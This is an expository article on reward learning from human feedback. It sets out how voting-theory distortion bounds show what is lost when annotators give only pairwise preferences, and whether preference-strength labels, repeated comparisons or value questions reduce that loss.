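# Preference-Strength Labels and Distortion in Reward Learning

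## Reward learning, distortion and preference strength

Reward learning is the stage of language-model training in which developers turn people's judgments about answers into a numerical score and use it to improve the model's answers. The judgments usually come from annotators, who read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. On many annotation screens, they also give a strength label, which rates how much better the preferred answer is on a short scale from "slightly better" to "much better".

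Distortion, a concept from voting theory, measures how much a group can lose in the worst case when someone chooses for it knowing only part of what its members want, typically how each member ranks the options. Reward learning from plain comparisons involves this kind of choice whenever annotators disagree. Strength labels add some of the missing information, so they might reduce the loss. Whether they do depends on how annotators use the scale and how training uses the labels.

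### From comparisons to a tuned model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Annotators then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. It is used mostly for style and for preferences that are hard to write down, and people can reasonably differ about both.

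A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and an answer. No annotator ever supplies the right number. Developers get from comparisons to numbers through the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise from scores:

P(x preferred to y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

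Here σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, it wins 95%. Because the win rates depend only on the gap, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the developer computes the loss

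−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjusts the reward model to make the total small. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same, about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3, and about 3.05 when it trails by 3. The formula needs to know which answer the annotator chose. It has no slot for how strongly.

When developers tune the language model on the finished reward, they subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a constant, λ, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In the ideal case, the tuned model's probability for each answer is the starting probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if the penalty is weak, a small difference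 in reward moves a lot of probability, so a small error in the reward model can become a large one in the tuned model.

### Many people, one reward

A single reward function describes a single person, or a crowd whose members all want the same thing and sometimes slip. To describe a crowd that disagrees, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user a separate set of utilities. A utility u(x) is a number between 0 and 1 for how good answer x is for that user. Each user then chooses by a private Bradley-Terry model:

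P(user prefers x to y) = σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))).

The factor β is the choice sharpness. At β = 5, a user whose utilities for two answers differ by 0.1 picks the better one 62% of the time, and if they differ by 0.7, 97% of the time. As β grows, choices become certain however small the gap. The average utility of an answer is the mean of all users' utilities for it, and a developer who wants to satisfy users on average would maximise it. Standard training fits one reward function to all users' comparisons at once. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the utility of a "mythical user".

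Ordinal information is about order alone, such as "this annotator prefers A to B". Cardinal information is about the size of values, or of the differences between them. Average utility is cardinal, and a small example shows how ordinal data can be misleading about it.

In a simple example, 100 annotators compare two answers, A and B. Sixty of them value A at 0.5 and B at 0.4, and the other forty value A at 0.2 and B at 0.9. If everyone reliably picks the answer they value more, A wins by 60 votes to 40. But A's average utility is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, while B's is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60, about 1.58 times that of the majority's choice.

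A reward model trained on these comparisons gives the majority's answer a higher reward. The best Bradley-Terry fit to a 60/40 split puts A ahead of B by log(60/40), or about 0.41, the same as if one person had chosen A 60% of the time. Tuning then enlarges A's lead. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and λ is 0.1, the tuned model gives A about 98% of the time.

More comparisons of the same kind would not help. Suppose the majority had the strong preferences instead, with sixty annotators valuing A at 0.9 and B at 0.2, and forty valuing A at 0.4 and B at 0.5. The votes are again 60 to 40, but now A is the right choice, with an average value of 0.70 against 0.32 for B. A method that receives only the votes has to treat the two populations alike, so it cannot choose correctly for both.

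Noisy choices carry some information about preference strength. At β = 5, A's lukewarm supporters would often pick B by accident, while B's keen supporters would rarely pick A, so A would win only about 38% of the comparisons and the reward model would correctly favour B. In this example, A wins a misleading majority only once β exceeds about 16. But the information is incomplete. Halpern and colleagues show that whenever the curve linking utility gaps to choice probabilities is not a straight line, two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in average utility, even with only two answers.

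### Distortion

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced a measure for this kind of loss. They had software agents in mind, which assign exact utilities to candidates but take part in elections that count only rankings. For a method f that picks an option from limited information,

distortion(f) = the largest possible value, over all populations, of (highest average utility of any option) / (average utility of the option f picks).

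A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best option. The figure of 1.58 is the ratio for one population. Distortion is the ratio for the worst population, so it is at least 1.58.

Without some restriction on utilities, worst-case distortion is infinite. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2022) gives an example with 100 voters split evenly between a and b. The supporters of a value it at 1 and b at 0, and the supporters of b value it at 100 and a at 0. The rankings are symmetric, so suppose a wins. Its total utility is then a hundredth of b's, and the gap grows without limit as the 100 is increased. Every rule that picks a single winner from rankings alone has infinite distortion for the same reason, so distortion can't be used to compare these rules.

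Voting theorists have mostly dealt with this in two ways, both of which Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, survey. One is to assume normalised utilities, usually by requiring that each person's utilities over all the options sum to 1. Nobody can then care a million times more than anybody else. With an even split between two options, the worst case has the winner's supporters nearly indifferent, at about 1/2 for each option, while the loser's supporters stand at 0 and 1. The averages are about 1/4 and 3/4, a ratio of 3. (Rescaling the 60/40 example in this way leaves B ahead, but the ratio drops from 1.58 to 1.46.)

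The other way is the metric setting, which replaces utilities with costs. People and options are points in a space, and an option's cost to a person is the distance between them. Distances obey the triangle inequality, which means a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Distortion becomes the chosen option's total cost divided by the lowest total cost. The geometry limits distortion because the losing option cannot be very close to the people who preferred the winner. Someone who prefers A is at least as close to A as to B, so by the triangle inequality that person's distance to B is at least half the distance D between A and B. Suppose n people split evenly between A and B, and A wins. Choosing A instead of B adds at most D to the cost for each of B's supporters and nothing to the cost for A's supporters, so the total added cost is at most nD/2. B's cost to A's supporters alone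 is at least nD/4. The added cost is therefore at most twice B's total cost, and the ratio is again at most 3.

Both assumptions are open to challenge. Aziz, in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the reasons for normalising utilities. Normalising gives each voter an equal say and removes the reward for exaggerating all one's utilities. It is also technically convenient, since there is little hope of a useful guarantee without it. Flanigan and colleagues reply, in effect, that normalisation excludes the realistic case where a minority has far more at stake than the majority. Gölz and colleagues use a weaker restriction, that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and assume Bradley-Terry choices. The best methods then have finite distortion without any geometric assumptions, but the distortion grows with choice sharpness.

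### What a strength label adds

On the annotator's screen the extra question is small. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) saw a query with two responses side by side and chose one of five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", with an optional box for notes. If the 100 annotators in the example had filled in that scale faithfully, the record would look like this:

| | A much better | A slightly better | About the same | B slightly better | B much better |
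|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

This row shows that the minority cares more. Choosing between the options also requires an exchange rate between the two labels. B wins if one "much better" counts for more than 1.5 times as much as one "slightly better", since 60/40 = 1.5. The true rate here is 7, because the utility gaps are 0.7 and 0.1. A rough guess at the rate would be enough in this case, but it might not be with a more lopsided vote.

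Scales differ in length and in what their labels mean. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales, which have no midpoint and so force a choice. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from NVIDIA, annotators had written instructions to choose "much better" if, for instance, one answer was entirely correct and the other contained a major mistake, and "better" if both were correct but one was significantly clearer. The guidelines also link "better" to a difference of one or two points in rated helpfulness and "much better" to a difference of at least two, so a difference of exactly two points fits both labels. The criteria concern faults in the answers, which may not reflect how much those faults matter to the reader.

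Developers have often collected preference-strength labels and then discarded the strength. Lambert notes that early RLHF projects with eight-point scales reduced each rating to a binary choice before training the reward model.

### The argument for strength labels

The case for keeping the strength, as a way to lower distortion, rests on five premises.

1. Order alone loses average utility. The 60/40 example establishes that this can happen. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a related result for a single developer who must trade off performance across prompts: no algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons can always find the model the developer likes best, because two developers may agree on the better answer to every prompt and disagree about which prompts matter. The loss among people is not inevitable, however. If both camps in a two-way split feel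 equally strongly, the majority's choice is also the one with the higher average. Strength labels have something to correct only where intensity and opinion go together.

2. The labels carry the missing information. "Much better" has to go with a larger utility gap than "slightly better", and for some purposes the size of the step has to be known too. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that ordinary rating scales meet the stricter requirement, since a score of 5 out of 5 does not mean five times as good as 1 out of 5. They ask annotators instead how much money an improvement would be worth. They also argue that choice frequencies are a poor substitute: nearly everyone will reject an answer with an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone will reject one with dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements the same importance.

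3. The training loss uses the information in a way that raises average utility. The plain loss ignores it. Developers can put strength into the loss, for example by demanding a larger reward gap for stronger labels, but a change to the formula is no guarantee of a better choice. For the 60/40 example the test is whether the new loss gives B the higher reward. A loss that only alters the size of A's lead leaves the majority's answer on top.

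4. Annotators report strength consistently. A label that depends on the hour or on the previous pair is partly noise, and the noise may differ between weak and strong labels. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged pairs a second time, they preferred the same response in 34 of 46 cases they had first marked "much" and in 17 of 29 they had first marked "slightly". Those figures concern only the side chosen. Agreement on the strength as well is a stricter standard.

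5. Different annotators' scales are comparable. Suppose the sixty mild supporters of A are people who write "much better" at any visible difference. The record then shows 60 strong votes against 40, and the labels confirm the mistake they were meant to correct. Whitfill and Slocum handle differing scales by dividing each annotator's values by their standard deviation, which puts everyone on the same spread. That removes a habit of using big numbers, but it equally removes a real difference in stakes, and the ratings alone cannot tell a developer which of the two was there. Aziz recalls an older objection, which the economist Lionel Robbins pressed in the 1930s, to comparing one person's utility with another's at all. An average over users takes such comparisons for granted, whether or not anyone collects strength labels.

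## What is lost when annotators report only which answer is better

The case for strength labels starts from the premise that order alone loses average utility. In the 60/40 example, the loss was a factor of 1.58. The loss is larger for other populations, and its size depends on the number of options, how reliably people choose, and how a training method turns their choices into a decision.

### Rankings without errors

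Early work on distortion assumed that voters rank all m options without error and that each voter's utilities sum to 1. Gölz and colleagues recount that, under these assumptions, any deterministic rule has a distortion of at least order m². Randomised rules can do better, but their distortion is still at least order √m.

An example with ten options shows where the m² comes from. Suppose the voters form nine equal camps, each with a different favourite, and everyone ranks the tenth option, T, second. If a rule picks T, every voter may value their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, so T may be worthless to everybody. To avoid this, the rule has to pick some camp's favourite. But that camp may be nearly indifferent, with a utility of about 0.1 for each option, while voters in the other eight camps split their utility equally between their own favourite and T, 0.5 each. The winner's average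 utility is then 0.011 and T's is 0.456, 41 times as high.

Choosing an option by lottery spreads the risk, but it can still give much lower average utility than the best option. Suppose there are 100 options and ten equal camps with different favourites. In any lottery, at least one camp's favourite has no more than a 10% chance of winning. If that camp values its favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values every option at 0.01, the favourite's average utility is 0.109 and the lottery's is at most 0.019. The favourite is therefore at least 5.7 times better on average.

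Among deterministic rules, counting first places gives the best guarantee, up to a constant factor. The winner has at least 1/m of the first places, and each voter who ranks it first values it at 1/m or more, so its average utility is at least 1/m². Voting theorists otherwise think little of this rule. The Borda rule, which scores an option by how many others it beats on each ballot, has infinite distortion and would pick T in the ten-option example. Gölz and colleagues count such results against the classical assumptions. A bound that grows with m is also of little practical use for language models, because a prompt has an enormous number of possible answers.

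### Users who choose with some noise

Gölz and colleagues replace error-free rankings with individual Bradley-Terry choices and give the developer comparisons from an unlimited number of users. The resulting bounds do not grow with m, but they do not shrink to 1 either. If each user supplies a single comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

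This floor is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. For large β it is close to β/2.

The proof uses a population in which a small group cares greatly and a large group hardly cares. For example, with β = 5 and 10,000 users, 247 enthusiasts could value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 9,753 users value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. When a is compared with another answer b, each enthusiast picks a 99.3% of the time, which is 49.3 percentage points above chance. Each member of the majority picks b 51.25% of the time, or 1.25 points above chance. The two groups cancel out because 247 × 49.3 and 9,753 × 1.25 are both about 12,200, so a wins half its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers are also split evenly, because each user values those answers equally.

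The average utility of a is 0.0247, which is 2.53 times the 0.0098 average of each other answer. The ratio comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steepest where the utility gap is small. A member of the majority shifts the choice probability by 0.0125 for a utility of 0.01, or 1.25 per unit of utility, while an enthusiast shifts it by only 0.493 for a whole unit. Each unit of the majority's utility therefore counts 2.53 times as much in the win rates as a unit of the enthusiasts' utility.

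The data would look the same whichever answer was the enthusiasts' favourite, so a training method can only pick one at random. With two possible answers, it picks the favourite half the time and the ratio is 1.43. With ten answers the ratio is 2.20, and it approaches 2.53 as the number of answers grows.

If each user compares several pairs, an unusual method could identify answer a, since the enthusiasts pick it in nearly every comparison that includes it. The floor still applies to any method that gives a probability of at most 1/m to an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. Most methods anyone would want to use, including RLHF, meet this condition. To prove that the floor applies, Gölz and colleagues make the majority like the other answers very slightly more. Answer a then narrowly loses every majority vote, so these methods give a probability of at most 1/m to the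 answer with the highest average utility.

### RLHF and Nash learning

RLHF does not reach this floor, because reward learning orders answers by win share, as the Borda rule does. Suppose every answer faces the same mix of opponents. At the minimum training loss, the fitted rewards predict exactly the share of contests each answer won, since otherwise raising or lowering that answer's reward would fit the data better. An answer's predicted share rises with its reward, so an answer that won a larger share must have a higher reward. With a weak enough penalty on drift, the tuned model puts nearly all its probability on the answer with the largest win share.

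An answer's win share depends heavily on which answers it is compared with. In a three-answer population that follows Gölz and colleagues' construction, again at β = 5, almost all comparisons involve answer b. Of 10,000 users, about 247 value b at 1, a at 0.58 and c at 0. About 195 value a at 1, c at 0.01 and b at 0. The rest value c at slightly more than 0.01 and the other two at 0. Against b, answer a ties and c wins very narrowly, so c has the largest win share and RLHF chooses it, even though a's average utility is 3.48 times c's. Answer a would also beat c head to head, but the data contain too few comparisons between them to change the result.

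Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a reward model. It looks for a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average when users compare an answer drawn from each. In the three-answer population, it never chooses c, because a beats c. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

The guarantee for Nash learning takes a few lines to prove. Its distribution wins at least half its contests against any rival, including the distribution with the highest average utility. At β = 5 the slopes of the logistic curve limit how far a win rate can stray from the utilities behind it:

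0 ≤ (win rate of Nash against best) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 × (average utility of Nash) − 0.493 × (average utility of best).

The best distribution's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times that of Nash learning, which equals the floor. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues have to apply the same inequality twice, once to compare the winner with its opponents and once to compare the best answer with them, so the factor is squared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that tunes the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

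RLHF does much worse when there is a limit on how far the tuned model may drift from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives answers a and b about half the time each and almost never gives c, and the limit keeps c rare, but most comparisons set a or b against c. At β = 5, let 6.3% of users value b at 1 and the other two at 0, while the rest value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. The majority nearly always picks c, so the comparisons barely reflect the moderate value it places on a. Answer a wins 4.8% of its contests with c, while b wins 6.9% because of the minority. The reward model therefore ranks b above a, and the tuned model gives b, although a's average utility is three times as high. At β = 10, the same construction gives a ratio of about 220.

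| Distortion at β = 5 | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least 2.53 | at least 2.53 |
| Nash learning | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| RLHF | between 3.48 and 6.42 | at least 3.48, growing exponentially with β |

When β is large and drift is not limited, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is twice the floor, and at most of order β². If the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound at any β. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena because it shows new and highly ranked models more often. This public site ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes.

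Nobody knows the right value of β for real users. Gölz and colleagues try 4.6, which describes a user who picks a worthless answer over an ideal one 1% of the time. The floor is then 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. Under this model, a developer who knew every user's utilities exactly could improve on Nash learning by a factor of at most 2.34, so strength labels could not add more than that. The room for improvement over RLHF is larger, but a developer could get some of it by changing the method, without new labels.

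### Does the noise already reveal strength?

Defenders of plain comparisons often argue that choice frequencies already contain the strength of preference. This is true when the developer asks one person many times. If a user with β = 5 picks x over y in 62% of repeated trials, the utility gap is log(0.62/0.38)/5, or about 0.1. With enough repeats of each pair, the developer learns every gap, and the distortion falls to 1.

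The calculation fails when the developer pools single answers from different people. In the 10,000-user example, a wins 50% of the time, so the formula gives a gap of zero, but the true average gap is 0.015 in a's favour. Noise alone does not cause this error. Gölz and colleagues recall a simpler model, which Caragiannis and Procaccia studied in 2011, where each person votes for a single option with a probability equal to their utility for it. Vote shares then estimate average utility correctly, even from one vote per person. Bradley-Terry choices lack this property because the probability of choosing an option is not a linear function of the utility gap.

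Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, determine how many times, d, each user must compare the same two language models on the same task for a developer to rank the models by average utility. They assume β is known. The required d depends on Δ, the smallest difference in average utility between any two models.

In the 10,000-user example, if each user judges a against b twice, 25.6% pick a both times and 25.6% pick b both times, so the tie remains. If each user judges three times, 13.7% pick a every time and 13.1% pick b every time. The third judgment begins to reveal the enthusiasts, who choose consistently, even though the overall vote is still tied.

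The obvious way to use the repeats is to estimate each user's utility gap, keep the estimate within its possible range of −1 to 1, and average over users. Aiyer and Shao show that this needs a number of repeats of order 1/Δ². For a user whose true gap is 1, the estimate can err only downwards, and adding more users does not average such errors away. A corrected estimate does far better. If a user picks x in W of the d repeats, it takes the gap to be

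(H(W) − H(d − W)) / β, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

The bias of this estimate falls exponentially with d, so on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats are enough. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can use fewer, up to a constant factor. Reducing Δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 roughly doubles the number of repeats needed, whereas the naive method's number would grow by a factor of 10,000. They also give a method that varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average, though a few users still get a long series of repeats.

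These results depend on people answering each repeated question afresh. A person who remembers their last answer may give it again, in which case the repeat adds no information. Existing datasets also have too few repeats. One Chatbot Arena dataset that Aiyer and Shao cite has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Whitfill and Slocum note that preference datasets typically hold only one comparison of any two answers to a prompt. With strength labels, annotators report directly what would otherwise have to be inferred from repeated answers.

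Noise may also not follow preference strength in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, point out that a developer would have to know the exact relationship in advance, and that for some plausible relationships even perfect knowledge of it is not enough. Suppose the chance of picking x over y is u(x) / (u(x) + u(y)), another form of the Bradley-Terry model. Someone who values two answers at 0.001 and 0.002 then chooses exactly like someone who values them at 0.4 and 0.8, so no number of repeated choices can distinguish them, although one has 400 times as much at stake. For this kind of noise, Zhao and colleagues prove that distortion grows at least in proportion to the number of options.

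### Losses without any disagreement

The argument so far has depended on users who disagree. But a language model answers many prompts, and if it cannot do its best on all of them, someone has to decide which matter more. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem addresses this situation and holds for any finite number of ordinal comparisons. In their setting, training must choose from a set of feasible models, such as those close enough to the starting model.

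In one illustration, two models answer three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has slightly better wording on the other two, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better overall by 99.6. If the medical prompt were worth 0.2 and the others 100 each, annotators would report the same preferences, but Model B would be the right choice.

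The theorem applies only when there is a trade-off. If training could produce a model with A's medical answer and B's wording, ordinal comparisons would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they had at the start. This is suggestive evidence at most that trade-offs occur, because a higher loss does not always mean a worse answer. The theorem shows that no algorithm avoids the damage in every case, but it does not establish how large the damage can be.

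Zhao and colleagues quantify this loss. They treat post-training as learning which of m existing strategies to use for each query, with strategies as the candidates and queries as the voters. They assume that the developer has unlimited, error-free comparisons of the results and that annotators never disagree. However, the model cannot tell all queries apart, so it must use the same strategy on some that would ideally get different ones. They prove that for any starting model and any training algorithm, there are utilities for which the distortion is at least of order √m. To do this, they group the queries that the model cannot tell apart, then assign utilities as in the classical lower bound for randomised voting rules.

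The losing strategy is often a compromise. The following example has the structure of one in their paper, with three queries that the model cannot distinguish:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Strategy C is not the best on any query, but it has the highest total. A beats C on two out of three queries and has the highest Borda score, so RLHF would reinforce A.

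Zhao and colleagues suspect that careful reasoning is such a compromise. A model that stops to check and revise its steps wastes time on easy problems but correctly solves some hard ones it would otherwise get wrong. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that included backtracking with a correct answer that did not. A language model standing in for the annotator chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, with either detailed or minimal labelling instructions. Since both answers in each pair were correct, the experiment measured only the disadvantage of backtracking. The sample excluded cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one, and whether these would outweigh the disadvantage depends on how often they occur. An annotator who could mark the direct answer as only slightly better would at least record that the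 disadvantage is small. Zhao and colleagues add that a small number of direct questions about value would remove most of the worst-case loss.

### When comparisons come from the model's own answers

The most serious result against RLHF, the exponential growth of its distortion with β, depends on an avoidable condition. In the example behind it, annotators mostly compared answers a and b with answer c, which the starting model almost never gives. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) traces the exponential growth to this mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model. It finds that with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards before tuning, RLHF's distortion is of order β × B, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of penalty strengths. B bounds the logarithm of the ratio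 between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 3.

When annotators compare answers drawn from the starting model, there is no mismatch, and the distortion is of order β, the same order as the lower bound for any method that learns from single comparisons. According to a plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF does not usually break down just because users differ, and a mismatch causes fairly moderate loss unless it is extreme.

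This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reward learning is hopeless for a divided population. It also gives developers a reason to collect fresh comparisons on the model they are about to tune, instead of reusing judgments of other models' answers. It is a much weaker reply to the premise about ordinal information. The comparisons lack the same information with or without a mismatch, so the floor of roughly β/2 still applies to RLHF. "Order β" also leaves the constant unspecified, which matters at realistic values. The three-answer population has a ratio of 3.48 even without a mismatch, so a gap above the floor of 2.53 remains for RLHF without clipping or a limit on drift.

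### Losses measured on ratings

All these figures describe worst cases, and the loss in real populations may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss on data that includes something like the utilities. Their first dataset has ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people at a public tasting event. For the second, they had a language model rate six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas, then combined the ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents.

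They rescaled the ratings to serve as utilities and simulated one comparison per respondent. In the main runs each respondent always picked the option they had rated higher, with ties broken at random. The learning methods had access to the comparisons but not the ratings. Each method produced a lottery over the options, and Brodkey and colleagues used the ratings of respondents outside the training data to compare its average utility with that of the best fixed lottery. They did this for several overlapping groups, such as age groups and coffee experts, and reported the ratio for the worst-off group, averaged over many runs:

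| Method | Coffee ratings | Answer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| New method, without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| New method, with group information | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Equal chance for every option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Ratios of 1.28 and 1.36 are mild, since the theoretical floor for error-free choices is infinite. Simulated Bradley-Terry noise changed the ratios little. At β = 4, where the floor is 2.07, Nash learning's ratios were 1.27 for coffee and 1.32 for answers. One of the coffee groups was the entire population, so Nash learning's average loss across everyone cannot have exceeded the worst-group figure of 1.28.

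Several features of the design keep the ratios low. There were only four or six options, and a limit on drift from the equal-chance lottery capped any coffee's chance at about 73%. In the coffee study, even the untrained lottery came within 12% of the best for the worst-off group, so the possible loss was small. A bounded rating scale also cannot record that one person cares a hundred times more than another, and differences of that kind produce the worst cases. The comparison did not include RLHF, so its loss on these data is unknown.

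The group results point to a different remedy. Brodkey and colleagues' method gives different lotteries to people in different groups, which brought the worst-group ratio down to 1.08 and 1.07 without any strength labels. This helps because groups can have opposite tastes. If two equally large groups each value their own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0, any single lottery gives an average utility of 0.5, even with perfect knowledge of preference strength, while giving each group its favourite raises the average to 1. However, group information helps only as far as it predicts taste. Where it predicts nothing, Brodkey and colleagues show that the worst-case floor is the same as before.

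## Value questions and threshold questions

Comparisons reveal preference strength only indirectly, and only when the same person makes many of them. A developer can also ask about strength directly. Voting theorists have worked out how much distortion falls when each person answers a few such questions. Asking each person for a few exact values reduces distortion considerably, and a single well-chosen yes-or-no question can reduce it even more.

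### What the questions ask

In the 60/40 example, the forty members of the minority value A at 0.2 and B at 0.9. One of them would answer four possible questions like this:

| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value question | How good is B for you, from 0 to 1? | 0.9 |
| Ratio question | Is B at least 4 times as good as A? | Yes (4.5 times) |
| Threshold question about a value | Is B worth at least 0.5 to you? | Yes (0.9) |
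| Threshold question about a difference | Is B better than A by at least 0.5? | Yes (0.7) |

Ratio questions don't measure how much is at stake. Someone who values A at 0.002 and B at 0.009 would answer every ratio question about the two the same way as someone who values them at 0.2 and 0.9.

A "much better" label is closest to the last row. An annotator who marks "B much better" reports that B is better by more than some threshold. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference come close to stating that threshold, but many other scales leave it to the annotator. Most of the theory concerns the first three rows, so it must be adapted to apply to comparisons.

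### Asking for the top few values

Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, start with a complete ranking from each person and add a limited number of questions. Their simplest method asks everyone for the values of their k favourite options, treats all other values as zero, and picks the option with the highest total. With m options, its distortion is at most

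1 + (m − 1)/k.

For ten options, the bound is 10 with one question per person and 4 with three. The bound holds even without normalisation, in which case rankings alone have infinite distortion.

To prove the bound, let y be the option the method picks and x the best one. The reported total for x cannot exceed the reported total for y, or the method would have picked x. The rest of x's value comes from people who never reported a value for it. Each of them reported values for k options they rank above x, so x is worth no more to them than the average of those k values. Summed over people, the unreported part of x's value is at most 1/k of the combined reported totals of the other m − 1 options, and none of those totals exceeds y's. So x is worth at most 1 + (m − 1)/k times as much as y.

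In the ten-option example with nine camps, the best option could be 41 times better than the one picked from rankings alone. With one value question per person, the nearly indifferent camp reports 0.1 and the other eight report 0.5. The method then picks the favourite of one of those eight, and T, which everyone ranked second, is only 6.8 times better. With two questions per person, the method picks T.

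Choosing the question more cleverly would not help much if each person answers only one. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that when utilities are unrestricted, every deterministic method that asks each person one value question has distortion of at least order m.

### Searching down the ranking

Neighbouring options in a ranking often have similar values, so asking about each in turn is wasteful. The second method of Amanatidis and colleagues looks for the places where the value drops. In its simplest form it treats each person as follows:

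1. It asks for the value v of the favourite option.
2. It finds the last option in the ranking that is worth at least v/√m. Since the ranking already sorts the values, it can ask about the middle option, discard half the list, and repeat. This takes about log₂ m questions.
3. It scores the favourite at v, every other option down to that point at v/√m, and the rest at 0.

It then picks the option with the highest total score. Scoring an option at v/√m understates its value by a factor of at most √m. Scoring it at 0 discards a value below v/√m. The total discarded from the best option is limited, because each person whose value was discarded reported a favourite worth more than √m times as much, and no favourite's total score exceeds the winner's. The understated and discarded values each contribute at most √m times the winner's value to the best option's total, so distortion is at most 2√m.

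The search is worthwhile only for long lists. With 10,000 options, it takes about 15 questions and guarantees a distortion of at most 200, while asking for the top 15 values guarantees at most 668. With 100 options and eight questions, searching guarantees at most 20, while asking for the top eight values guarantees at most 13.4.

Adding more levels between v and v/m makes the rounding finer. With about log₂ m levels, each roughly half the one above, the bound drops below 4 however many options there are. Each level needs its own search, so the number of questions is of order log² m, or about 200 for 10,000 options.

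Nearly all of these can be ratio questions, since the search only needs to know whether an option is at least a certain fraction as good as the favourite. If each person's utilities sum to 1, even the opening value question is unnecessary. Suppose we learn from ratio questions that someone's second and third options are each half as good as the favourite and the rest are worthless. The favourite must then be worth 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 0.5. Amanatidis and colleagues show that order log² m ratio questions are enough for constant distortion when utilities are normalised this way. But the normalisation supplies the information about stakes that ratio questions leave out, so the result doesn't help when some people care more than others.

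### How few questions are enough

No annotator will answer 200 questions about one prompt, so it matters how few questions are enough. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, prove that a deterministic method needs at least order log m value questions per person for constant distortion, which leaves a gap between this lower bound and the known upper bound of order log² m. Their proof gives a minimum distortion of m^(1/(3k))/8 for k questions, where k is between 2 and log m. This minimum is large only when m is very large. With a million options and two questions, it is 1.25.

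They also study average cases, with every person's value for every option drawn independently from the same distribution. Average distortion is the expected value of the best option divided by the expected value of the chosen one. Every voting rule that uses only rankings has an average distortion of order m for some distributions, which is about the same as picking an option at random.

The distribution behind this result makes every value 0 or 1, with 1 so rare that on average there is only one in the whole electorate. One person likes one option, and everyone else is indifferent between all the options but still submits a ranking, so the one real preference is lost among thousands of arbitrary ones. Strength information matters most when strong preferences are rare like this. When values are spread evenly over an interval, even a random pick has an average distortion of at most 2.

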